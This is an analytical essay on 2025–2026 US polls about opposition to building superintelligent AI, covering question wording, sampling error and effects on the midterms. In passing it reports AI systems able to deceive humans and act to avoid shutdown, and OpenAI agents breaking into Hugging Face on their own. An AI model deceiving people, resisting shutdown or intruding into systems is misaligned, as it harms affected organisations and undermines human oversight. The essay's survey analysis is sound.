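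A change of wording is therefore more likely than sampling error to remove the majority. Different wording could bring opponents below 50% and still leave them the largest group, but it would be less likely to put supporters of building superintelligent AI ahead. When Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov had, opposition to the pause was only 2 to 6 points higher, and the rest of the difference was among people who took neither side.

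Offering voters a different choice could change the result much more. If they could answer "only once it is safe", about 30% might still say superintelligent AI should never be built, as in 2025. If the choice were between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safeguards, as few as 21% might choose the ban. If the question were whether companies should wait until they can show control, more than 80% might say yes. All of these results are compatible with the 58%, because a voter who wants companies to wait until they can control superintelligent AI could oppose building it now and still prefer mandatory safeguards to a temporary ban.

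## What other surveys say about building, banning or slowing advanced AI

If rewording the question can move the 58% by ten points, we shouldn't expect surveys that ask different questions to reproduce it. A fairer test is whether voters with one consistent set of opinions could have given all the published answers. No other pollster seems to have asked simply whether people support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But several have asked about prohibiting it or waiting until it is safe, and many more have asked whether AI in general is developing too fast.

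### The same firm's survey a year earlier

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 64% of adults wanted to prevent superhuman AI or wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead, and the firm classed 16% as "ambiguous". According to the Future of Life Institute, 5% chose "as quickly as possible".

The firm asked the same question about "expert-level AI", meaning systems that match skilled human professionals and work on their own. For that technology, 17% said never, compared with 30% for superhuman AI, and 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety, compared with 34%. Respondents evidently distinguished between the two and weren't just expressing a general dislike of AI.

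The institute released the survey days before an open letter on superintelligence. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that the letter called for a ban until the technology was reliably safe and controllable. One of the survey's answer options contained almost the same condition. The institute could therefore count people who might accept superhuman AI one day together with the 30% who said never, and the resulting 64% suits the letter better than the 30% alone.

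Majorities of 53% to 67% also considered each of six possible benefits of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it. Similar majorities, 61% to 66%, considered each of the six risks a good reason not to. Many respondents seem to have thought the benefits were real but could wait.

People who scored higher on the firm's test of AI knowledge gave the risks more weight. On average, about 75% of the highest scorers called each of the six risks a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 50% of the lowest scorers. For the benefits, the averages were much closer, at 62% and 54%. 72% of the highest scorers and 49% of the lowest wanted to prevent superhuman AI or wait for proof of safety.

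The test rewarded knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down, which gave an advantage to people who had followed the alarming news about AI. The score therefore partly measures exposure to the case against building superintelligence, and its link to opposition doesn't by itself show that people turn against superintelligence once they understand AI.

People who described themselves as knowledgeable, by contrast, leaned toward building advanced AI. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported its unrestricted development. So did 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning, a rare majority in favor. But the firm doesn't say how many AI workers it interviewed, and a sample of 2,000 adults would normally include too few for a reliable figure.

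### Why 64% then and 58% now do not show a decline

The six-point drop from 64% may not mean that opposition fell, because the two surveys seem to have offered different answer options. The 64% includes people who wanted to wait for proof of safety, and the 2026 question, as Tech.co describes it, had no such option. The same firm ran both surveys at the same time of year, and the gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce between samples of these sizes (about five points, with the design effect of 1.85 used earlier).

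We can't tell from the two surveys whether opinion hardened, softened or stayed the same. If opinion didn't change, and 82% of the people who wanted to wait would answer "oppose" when they could only support or oppose, total opposition would be 30% plus 28%, or 58%. If opinion hardened, so that 40% said never and 36% wanted to wait, and half of those who wanted to wait answered "oppose", the total would also be 58%.

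Differences in population and wording also make the comparison less exact. The 2026 survey polled registered voters, who worry slightly more about AI than other adults do, judging by the Demand Progress survey. This should, if anything, have raised the 2026 figure. Respondents in 2025 read a long description, which may have raised that year's figure.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed that the development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Forty-five percent strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure.

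In June, the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should wait until they can control AI smarter than humans. Agreement was 82%, 13 points higher than for the February question, while disagreement was almost the same, at 8%. Nearly all of the difference was in the "not sure" group, which was down to 10%. The February question used the word "superintelligence" without explaining it and put several conditions in one sentence. The June question was shorter and plainer, which probably explains the gap better than a surge in support for a ban.

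The lead-up to the February survey's question also favoured agreement. Respondents had already chosen between six pairs of statements about AI, and the proposal to prohibit superintelligence appeared under the title "Keeping Humans in Charge". Even so, it was the least popular of the five proposals listed first under that title. The other four, which included requiring a way to shut down powerful systems, drew 76% to 85% agreement.

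Voters reacted similarly to an actual bill. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders announced his proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Data for Progress then asked just over 1,300 likely voters about the bill. The firm released the results on September 9, and 68% supported the bill while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. If about a third of the sample was Republican, the margin of error for that group would be roughly 6 points, so the Republican majority is unlikely to be due to chance. Coxon resigned from Anthropic only a day before the results came out, so his warning can't have had much effect on them.

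Common Dreams summarises the question but doesn't quote it, so we don't know whether respondents read any arguments against the bill or learned that Sanders was behind it, which might have put off some Republicans.

Support for a legal ban on superintelligent AI (68%) is 10 points higher than opposition to companies building it (58%). These results are hard to reconcile, because anyone who wants a ban should also oppose companies building it, so support for a ban should be lower. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points between these two surveys.

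The pause is probably part of the reason, because it would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. A voter who mainly wants regulation could therefore support the bill without a firm view on superintelligence. The bill's definition may also have mattered, because it covers AI that can resist human attempts to shut it down, which sounds more dangerous than AI that is very good at research and strategy. Only 7% of respondents took neither side, whereas in February 24% had been unsure about prohibiting superintelligence. Data for Progress may have pressed undecided respondents to choose, or respondents may have found a bill easier to judge than an abstract principle.

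### Whether AI is developing too fast

Most surveys on this subject ask about the speed of AI development in general. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the closest in timing to the Bryson Gillette survey, with interviews from September 24 to 28. Of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 points.

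AP-NORC used a probability-based panel and interviewed some people by telephone, so its result doesn't depend on people who sign up for online surveys. The result is a useful check on the general mood, but it can't confirm the 58%, because people's views on the pace of AI can differ from their views on superintelligence. Someone might want today's chatbots to improve more slowly and still look forward to superintelligence, or enjoy the chatbots and not want companies to build superintelligence. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

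Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%, saying so. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody unsure. If we exclude unsure respondents, Pew's figure rises to 75%, and opinion seems to have softened by September rather than held steady through a summer of AI security incidents.

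A simpler explanation may be that people who would have told Pew they were unsure told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. The remaining answers had similar totals in the two surveys, with 37% telling Pew that the pace was about right, that it was too slow, or that they were not sure, and 35% telling AP-NORC that it was about right or too slow. If this explanation is right, opinion changed little between February and September.

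Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it was too slow. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Both organisations use online panels, and the figures from Pew and AP-NORC fall about halfway between theirs. These results don't suggest that online panels always exaggerate concern about AI, but a single online survey could easily be 7 points too high or too low.

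According to the headline of a poll CBS News published on September 18, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The headline doesn't give the percentage who wanted each. For an earlier poll on AI, in May, CBS News (2026) had YouGov interview 2,064 adults, weighted the responses by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote, and reported a margin of error of 2.7 points. The September poll may well have used the same methods.

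The CBS headline result is compatible with Bryson Gillette's 58%. Stopping AI development would end improvements to chatbots and to tools for finding medicines. A voter who wants those improvements but doesn't want companies to build machines that outdo humans at nearly everything would tell CBS to slow AI down and tell Bryson Gillette that they oppose superintelligent AI.

Voters also prefer caution when they hear an argument for speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News survey in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. However, "careful" is an attractive word, and many people who want superintelligence would also want companies to build it carefully, so the 8 in 10 are not all opponents of superintelligence.

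### Surveys with lower opposition

Half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast, the lowest recent figure on pace and 14 points below AP-NORC's survey later that month. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores. The organisation had no obvious reason to want a low figure, since the AI industry had made Bores a top target during his failed run for Congress. The gap between the two polls is too large to be chance. Different wording or answer options are the more likely explanation, although Gold doesn't quote the question. The late-September news about OpenAI's agents came between the polls, but it would have had to change a great many minds in a couple of weeks.

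This result can be compared with the 58% because Bryson Gillette also surveyed registered voters in September. If both polls are accurate and only half of registered voters thought AI was moving too fast, then at least 8% of voters opposed superintelligent AI but did not think AI was moving too fast. That is possible, since superintelligence would be a much bigger step than another year of ordinary progress.

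People can also think AI is moving too fast without being pessimistic about it. In Blue Rose Research's survey, 57% said "too fast", while 41% were pessimistic about the future development of AI and 44% were optimistic. So at least 16% thought AI was moving too fast but weren't pessimistic about its development. The Economist/YouGov poll found much more pessimism two months later, with 51% pessimistic and 25% optimistic, but it asked about AI's effects on society. Someone could expect the technology to do well and still be pessimistic about those effects.

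Older surveys sometimes found more support for letting AI development continue. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected polls on AI, lists a 2023 poll by the firm Public First in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. Opinion has probably become more cautious since then, but the same collection includes a Data for Progress survey in which 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI, so the wording of the question already mattered a lot. "The same pace" also meant something different in 2023, so someone who was happy with it then could reasonably say that AI is moving too fast now without having changed their views.

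Surveys that offer regulation as an option are the strongest evidence against reading the 58% as a call for a ban. In the June survey described in the previous section, two-thirds of likely voters preferred required safeguards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO. Voters were pessimistic about AI, but they worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families, and wanted policymakers to set up guardrails.

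### How the results fit together

The table lists the main surveys from late 2025 onwards. A sponsor marked "own" means the organisation ran or commissioned the survey for itself.

| Pollster | Sponsor | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On superintelligence** | | | | | |
| Bryson Gillette | Presumably Future of Life Institute | Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% never or only once safe; 16% go ahead |
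| Not found | Future of Life Institute | Feb 19–20, 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is consensus that it is safe | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Own | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies should wait until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress | Not found | Early Sept 2026 | 1,300+ likely voters | Bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
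| Bryson Gillette | Not found | End of Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| **On pace** | | | | | |
| Fox News | Own | Dec 2025 | Registered voters, number not found | Careful or rapid development | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Pew Research Center | Own | Feb 17–23, 2026 | Adults, number not found | Speed of AI | 63% too fast, 19% right, 2% too slow |
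| Blue Rose Research | Not found | March 2026 | 6,594 people | Speed of AI | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow |
| YouGov | The Economist | May 2026 | Americans, number not found | Speed of AI | 71% too fast |
| Not found | Alex Bores's organisation | Sept 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Speed of AI | Half too fast |
| CBS News | Own | Sept 2026 | Americans, number not found | Slow or stop AI | Slow but not stop; percentages not found |
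| AP-NORC | Own | Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI | 64% too fast, 27% right, 8% too slow |

None of these surveys found majority public support for building superintelligent AI or speeding up AI. The highest figure for the faster or less restricted option is the 25% who opposed the Sanders bill, and some of them may only have wanted milder rules.

Voters with views much like those of the adults in the 2025 survey could have given most of the answers about superintelligence. Suppose that 30% would never allow it, 34% would allow it once it was safe, 16% would go ahead and the rest had no clear view. The 58% who were opposed would then be everyone who said never and most of those who wanted to wait. The 69% who agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it is safe would be both of those groups and a few of the undecided. Reaching 82% would take nearly all of the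 undecided, which is plausible for a statement that few people would object to. Only the Data for Progress result fits badly, because it requires people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe to have supported a permanent ban. They may have done so because they wanted the pause, or because they didn't notice the word "permanent", if it was in the question.

The most consistent finding is support for keeping AI under human control. AP-NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to do this. In February, 83% of likely voters agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and in June, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Agreement might be high whatever people thought about superintelligence, because hardly anyone would argue for losing control. But respondents in the February survey still favored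 human control by 77% to 11% when it was set against the argument that mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems.

Party differences depend heavily on the question. In June, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies should wait until they could control AI smarter than humans. The gap was 9 points on the Sanders bill, and 17 points when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing "too fast". The margin of error for Republicans alone was around 5 points, so we can't be sure that most of them thought this. Republicans seem to share Democrats' worry about control but are less keen on bans and slowdowns. Tech.co gives no party breakdown for the 58%, so the gap there could be modest or wide.

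The surveys' results on age conflict. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Blue Rose Research also found that younger people were more optimistic. But AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. Differences in the questions may explain the conflict, since a young person can be excited about AI and still want it to slow down.

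Recruitment is another possible explanation. Young people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with AI, and AP-NORC's random selection would reach more young people who aren't. If so, and if Bryson Gillette recruited from an online panel in 2026, its sample probably had too few worried young voters, and true opposition was somewhat higher than 58%.

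## Why voters say they are worried

The survey's best clue to voters' reasons is that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. Mousicos reported this separately from the finding that 58% opposed companies building it, without a table showing how people who gave one answer responded to the other question. Readers therefore can't tell how many voters gave both answers, let alone whether one view led to the other.

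If the firm asked every respondent both questions, the two totals imply that between 19% and 58% of voters gave both answers. The implications for opposition in each group depend on where the true figure lies in that range.

| Share who gave both answers | Opposition among those who expected little or no control | Opposition among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 31% | 100% |
| 35% | 58% | 58% |
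| 50% | 82% | 21% |
| 58% | 95% | 0% |

In the first row, everyone who doesn't expect humans to lose control opposes building superintelligent AI, while most of those who do expect it are not opposed, which would be very strange. In the second row, the two views are unrelated. It seems safe to assume that people who expect humans to lose control are at least as likely as others to oppose building the technology. If so, the overlap is at least 35%, and at least six in ten opponents expect humans to lose control. Up to 23% of all voters could still oppose superintelligent AI without expecting humans to lose control of it.

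Even the last row wouldn't show what caused the opposition. A voter who dislikes AI companies might oppose what they are building and then choose the gloomiest answer about control. "Little or no control" can also describe different fears. Some people may imagine machines that resist being switched off, and others a society that gradually hands its decisions to machines because machines make better ones.

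### Human survival and control

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another poll.

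The 73% is high partly because the question asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably be concerned. In The Argument's poll a few months earlier, only 27% thought extinction was likely. Concern also doesn't always mean wanting AI development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. So at least 43% of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose to stop.

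People seem to worry more about AI that surpasses humans than about AI in general. The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* summarises a September CNN poll in which three-quarters of Americans were more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth. Nearly nine in ten felt that way about the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence. That is about 30 points more than the 58% who opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The two surveys covered different populations, but the gap suggests that many people are uneasy about superintelligence but don't oppose building it.

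Fewer people worry about losing control in their own lives. In a June survey by Verasight on the effects of AI, 48% worried about losing control over decisions that affected them. Bryson Gillette asked about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so its 61% can include people who feel in control of the AI they use now.

### Misuse and cyberattacks

The Quinnipiac poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, and 33% chose AI agents. People had to pick the greater of the two concerns, so some of the 52% may also have worried about AI agents. CBS News reported in the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

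Still, the 52% matters for interpreting opposition to superintelligence. A voter who fears misuse might oppose companies building superintelligence because it would obey its owners, or whoever stole it. Proof that humans could control it would reassure a voter who worries about rogue machines, but might do little to reassure one who worries about criminals or governments.

Cyberattacks could belong in either category. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers is a human doing harm, while the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted on their own. The Quinnipiac question didn't separate out cyberattacks, so neither percentage measures how many people fear them.

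The closest figures concern privacy. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 6% a positive one. This was the worst result among the 13 areas of life it asked about in two surveys that year. Heavy users of AI were as pessimistic as people who hadn't used it in the past month. But privacy covers much more than hacking, including what companies do with data people give them willingly.

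### Jobs

Job losses are a more familiar worry than superintelligence, and people have become more worried about them. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, while 7% expected an increase. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost the same answers, but 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected fewer opportunities, compared with 57% of people born between 1928 and 1945. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs.

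Far fewer people worry about losing their own job. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a broader question that included reduced hours, and 29% of all adults were worried. Another 30% of its respondents weren't working, and excluding them raises the share to about 41%.

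The gap between 70% and 30% may partly reflect people's optimism about themselves. It may also reflect concern for others, as when a retired couple worries about their grandchildren's prospects. Either way, people who don't feel personally at risk can still oppose superintelligent AI because they worry about jobs.

A machine that was better than people at nearly everything would threaten many more jobs than today's AI, so fear of losing jobs is a sensible reason to oppose it, but it is also a reason to oppose much weaker systems. If jobs are the main concern, some of the 58% may be objecting to more of what they already see at work, and might accept superintelligence if they could count on keeping their income.

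### Trust in the people in charge

Distrust of AI companies' leaders was central to the argument about the midterms in Johnson's Time essay. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

People were even harsher about big technology companies developing data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California, in which 71% did not trust these companies *at all* to act in society's best interest when developing data centres. The two results aren't directly comparable, because data centres bring local complaints about electricity and water, and the surveys may have offered different answer options.

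In the same survey, 59% had no trust at all in the national government on this issue. Having a government build superintelligence instead of companies might win over some opponents, but many people would distrust the government too. Independent checks seem more popular. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

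Voters have also grown more suspicious of technology companies over a period that began before the debate about superintelligence. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters now consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% say the opposite. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, the figures were 35% and 58%. AI has probably contributed to the change, but voters have had other complaints about these companies since 2019, including social media.

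### Whether people want the future on offer

Most of these worries are about something going wrong. But *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, November 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked slightly more than 2,000 US adults about futures that, according to Teslo, AI companies describe as success.

Respondents disliked most of the AI futures the survey described. Sixty-five percent rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", and suspects they sense that it would take away the influence they now have through their work and their place in institutions.

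If that is correct, proving that superintelligence is safe would not be enough to win people over. The result on work also suggests that people's fears about jobs go beyond pay, because a world without work might come with a guaranteed income. But respondents may not have believed in the guarantee. Many people will take "a world without work" to mean unemployment, however generous a future the companies have in mind. The phrase "run by superintelligent AI" also describes machines in charge, whereas some supporters of superintelligence want a tool that people direct.

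Some voters might accept such a tool. Although 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, so at least 14% objected to AI running the world without wanting to rule out superintelligent agents altogether.

In the same survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Bryson Gillette's figure was also 58%, but for a different question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% chose to stop AI, but respondents could choose to slow it down instead. At least 13% of Blue Rose's respondents would have stopped AI from advancing but did not say that superintelligent agents should never exist. A few may have had a careful reason, such as wanting a temporary halt. Others had probably not thought about how the two answers fit together.

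### Expected benefits and everyday use

People also expect some benefits from AI. In a survey in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, while 16% expected a negative effect. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas surveyed in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. In September, CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances, and in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey majorities considered such benefits a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

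People are less optimistic about AI in treatment than in research. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% thought AI would do more harm than good in health care and 43% thought the reverse. Even if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would want both the AI and a human to read them, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone. Many people evidently want the discoveries AI could make but also want a person involved in decisions about their own bodies. That attitude fits well with opposing a superintelligence that humans couldn't control.

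Many people also use AI without trusting it. In the same poll, 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. But 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 27% of adults must belong to both groups. YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern in February, when 63% had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it.

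Voters' use of AI is weak evidence against the 58% figure. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe, check the answer and still not want its maker to build superintelligent AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin reported that even among people who use AI daily, 73% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and data centres.

People who use AI regularly do tend to have a milder view of it overall. Among heavy users in Annenberg's survey, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who hadn't used it in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more.

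### Superintelligence or technology companies in general

The 58% may have a considered view of superintelligence, or they may mostly have a general dislike of AI and the companies that make it. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from around the start of March in which 57% of registered voters said AI's costs outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite. If the 57% were largely the same people who later opposed superintelligent AI, mentioning superintelligence may have added little to their opposition. But similar totals can come from different people, just as the 58% and the 61% can.

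However, the CNN poll found more concern about AI surpassing humans than about AI's rapid growth, and Bryson Gillette's respondents in 2025 were more willing to accept expert-level AI than superhuman AI. So people take some account of how powerful the technology would be.

Views on AI in general are also fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. That is nearly as high as the 0.66 for how often they used AI. People who make up an opinion on the spot wouldn't be that consistent. However, the calculation leaves out people who weren't sure, and a lasting distrust of technology companies would also produce stable answers.

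Distrust of the companies can be a considered reason for opposition. A voter who thinks an executive would use superintelligence to gain power has reason to oppose that executive building it, even without knowing how AI works. We would like to know how much of the opposition would remain if someone else were building the technology, or if it were less powerful.

A survey experiment could test whether voters mainly distrust the companies or object to superintelligent AI itself. The pollster would randomly give each respondent one of four versions of the question. The builder would be either technology companies or an international group of scientists, and the technology either superintelligent AI or AI about as capable as today's. If distrust of companies explains most of the opposition, opposition should fall sharply when scientists are the builders. If people object to superintelligence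 itself, opposition should fall sharply when the technology is about as capable as today's AI. GovAI, a research organisation, used random assignment in an earlier survey to test whether people associate "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" with different applications.

The experiment would need a larger sample than Bryson Gillette's. With 2,000 respondents, each comparison would be between two groups of 1,000. If the design effect were 1.85, as in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. With 1,000 respondents, it would be more than 8 points, large enough to hide a moderate effect.

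To test the role of control, the pollster could ask a random half of respondents to suppose that independent scientists had shown humans could reliably control superintelligent AI. If opposition were much lower in that half, that would be much better evidence that fear of losing control causes it than any overlap between the 58% and the 61%. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because some respondents wouldn't believe the scientists. The pollster should also ask that half whether they believed the claim, and interview everyone again a few weeks later to see whether their answers had changed.

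## Whether opposition to superintelligence moved votes in the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. They also took at least five governorships from Republicans, including those of Texas and Ohio, according to Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). So the midterms did go "in a certain direction", as Mousicos had suggested AI fears might make them. But elections go one way or another for many reasons, and opposition to superintelligent AI could have contributed only if all of the following were true:

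- Many voters opposed it.
- It mattered enough to some of them to affect their vote.
- Those voters saw a difference between the candidates on it.
- They leaned towards one party, since otherwise their votes would cancel out.

Bryson Gillette's survey measures only the number of opponents, and the 58% figure is good enough for that purpose. Even if fairer wording lowered it to 48%, that would still be tens of millions of people. The other three conditions need evidence from other sources.

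### How much AI weighed with voters

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at a Newsweek webinar on November 10 and called AI "literally the bottom option", as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). We couldn't find the exact question through web searches, but Buchanan's phrase suggests that voters picked one answer from a list. We don't know whether data centres were a separate option.

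When voters can pick only one issue, even the leading one gets a modest share. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), 23% of voters named inflation and the economy as their top concern, and 14% named healthcare, the second most common choice. An issue that many people rank third or fourth can still get close to 0%.

A much larger figure, 56%, also circulated. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a post by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, includes a headline from the website Tech Insider that begins "56% Cite AI in Vote", but EPIC gave no source for the number. It is almost certainly the sum of two results from the NBC News exit poll. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports that 23% of voters in that poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one. The headline mentions only AI, though the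 question also covered data centres.

Both figures can be right. For example, a voter in Ohio whose electricity bill has gone up might call the cost of living and corruption crucial, and AI and data centres a major factor. NBC would count her in the 56%. If Cygnal asked her for the one thing that drove her vote, she would choose the cost of living, so Cygnal would not count her as voting on AI.

NBC's other results show that voters readily called an issue a crucial or major factor. The share was 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. Adding the 56% brings the total to 382%, so the average voter gave nearly four of these five issues that rating.

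The polling organisation TrueDot.ai tested the effect of this kind of question in a survey of 1,952 registered voters on October 29, which OpenAI paid for. It split the sample in half at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced them. Chance would very rarely produce a 24-point gap between groups of nearly 1,000 people. Lundry points out that many people will say an issue mattered if a pollster asks how much it did, but not if they can first say that it didn't.

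OpenAI would presumably prefer voters not to care about data centres, so there is reason to be careful with the survey's lower figures. But the comparison between the two halves of the sample is hard to bias, because TrueDot assigned people at random and the 57% is from the same survey. If NBC's 56% fell in the same proportion, it would be about a third.

| Survey | What voters were asked | Result |
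|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote (apparently one choice) | 1% AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres |
| AP Voter Poll, election | How important a factor it was | About 25% called AI data centres crucial |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Whether data centres influenced their vote, then how much | 33% influenced |
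| NBC News exit poll | How important a factor it was | 56% called AI and data centres crucial or major |
| TrueDot, October 29 | How much data centres influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |

The October NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which argues that even 3% is a sign of a new political issue, since nobody would have named data centres in 2024. That is fair, and it fits The Argument's early-summer finding that 6% of voters put AI among their top *two* issues.

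The exit polls may be less independent than they look. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. But CBS News noted in 2025 that the research company SSRS had run one voter survey that year for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If NBC, CBS and the Associated Press shared interviews again in 2026, their matching results count as one piece of evidence rather than three.

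None of these questions measures how many people would have voted differently. For judging Tech.co's suggestion, 1% is probably too low and 56% much too high. A voter torn between two candidates might decide on an issue she ranks fourth, and Cygnal's question would not count her. But a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centres a crucial factor even if she would have voted the same way without them.

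None of them mentions superintelligence either. However many voters based their choice on AI, fewer must have based it on superintelligence, because the first group also includes people worried about jobs, chatbots and electricity bills.

Few voters said AI drove their vote. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Buchanan.

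### Whether voters saw a difference between the parties

In late September, AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. The 2-point Democratic lead is well within the survey's margin of error for a gap between two answers, which is nearly 4 points.

Still, 44% of adults thought one party was better on AI. Many of them probably trust their own party on most subjects, in which case AI wouldn't have changed their vote. The 39% who trusted neither party include the people one would most expect to be alarmed about AI, and they had no clear way to vote on it.

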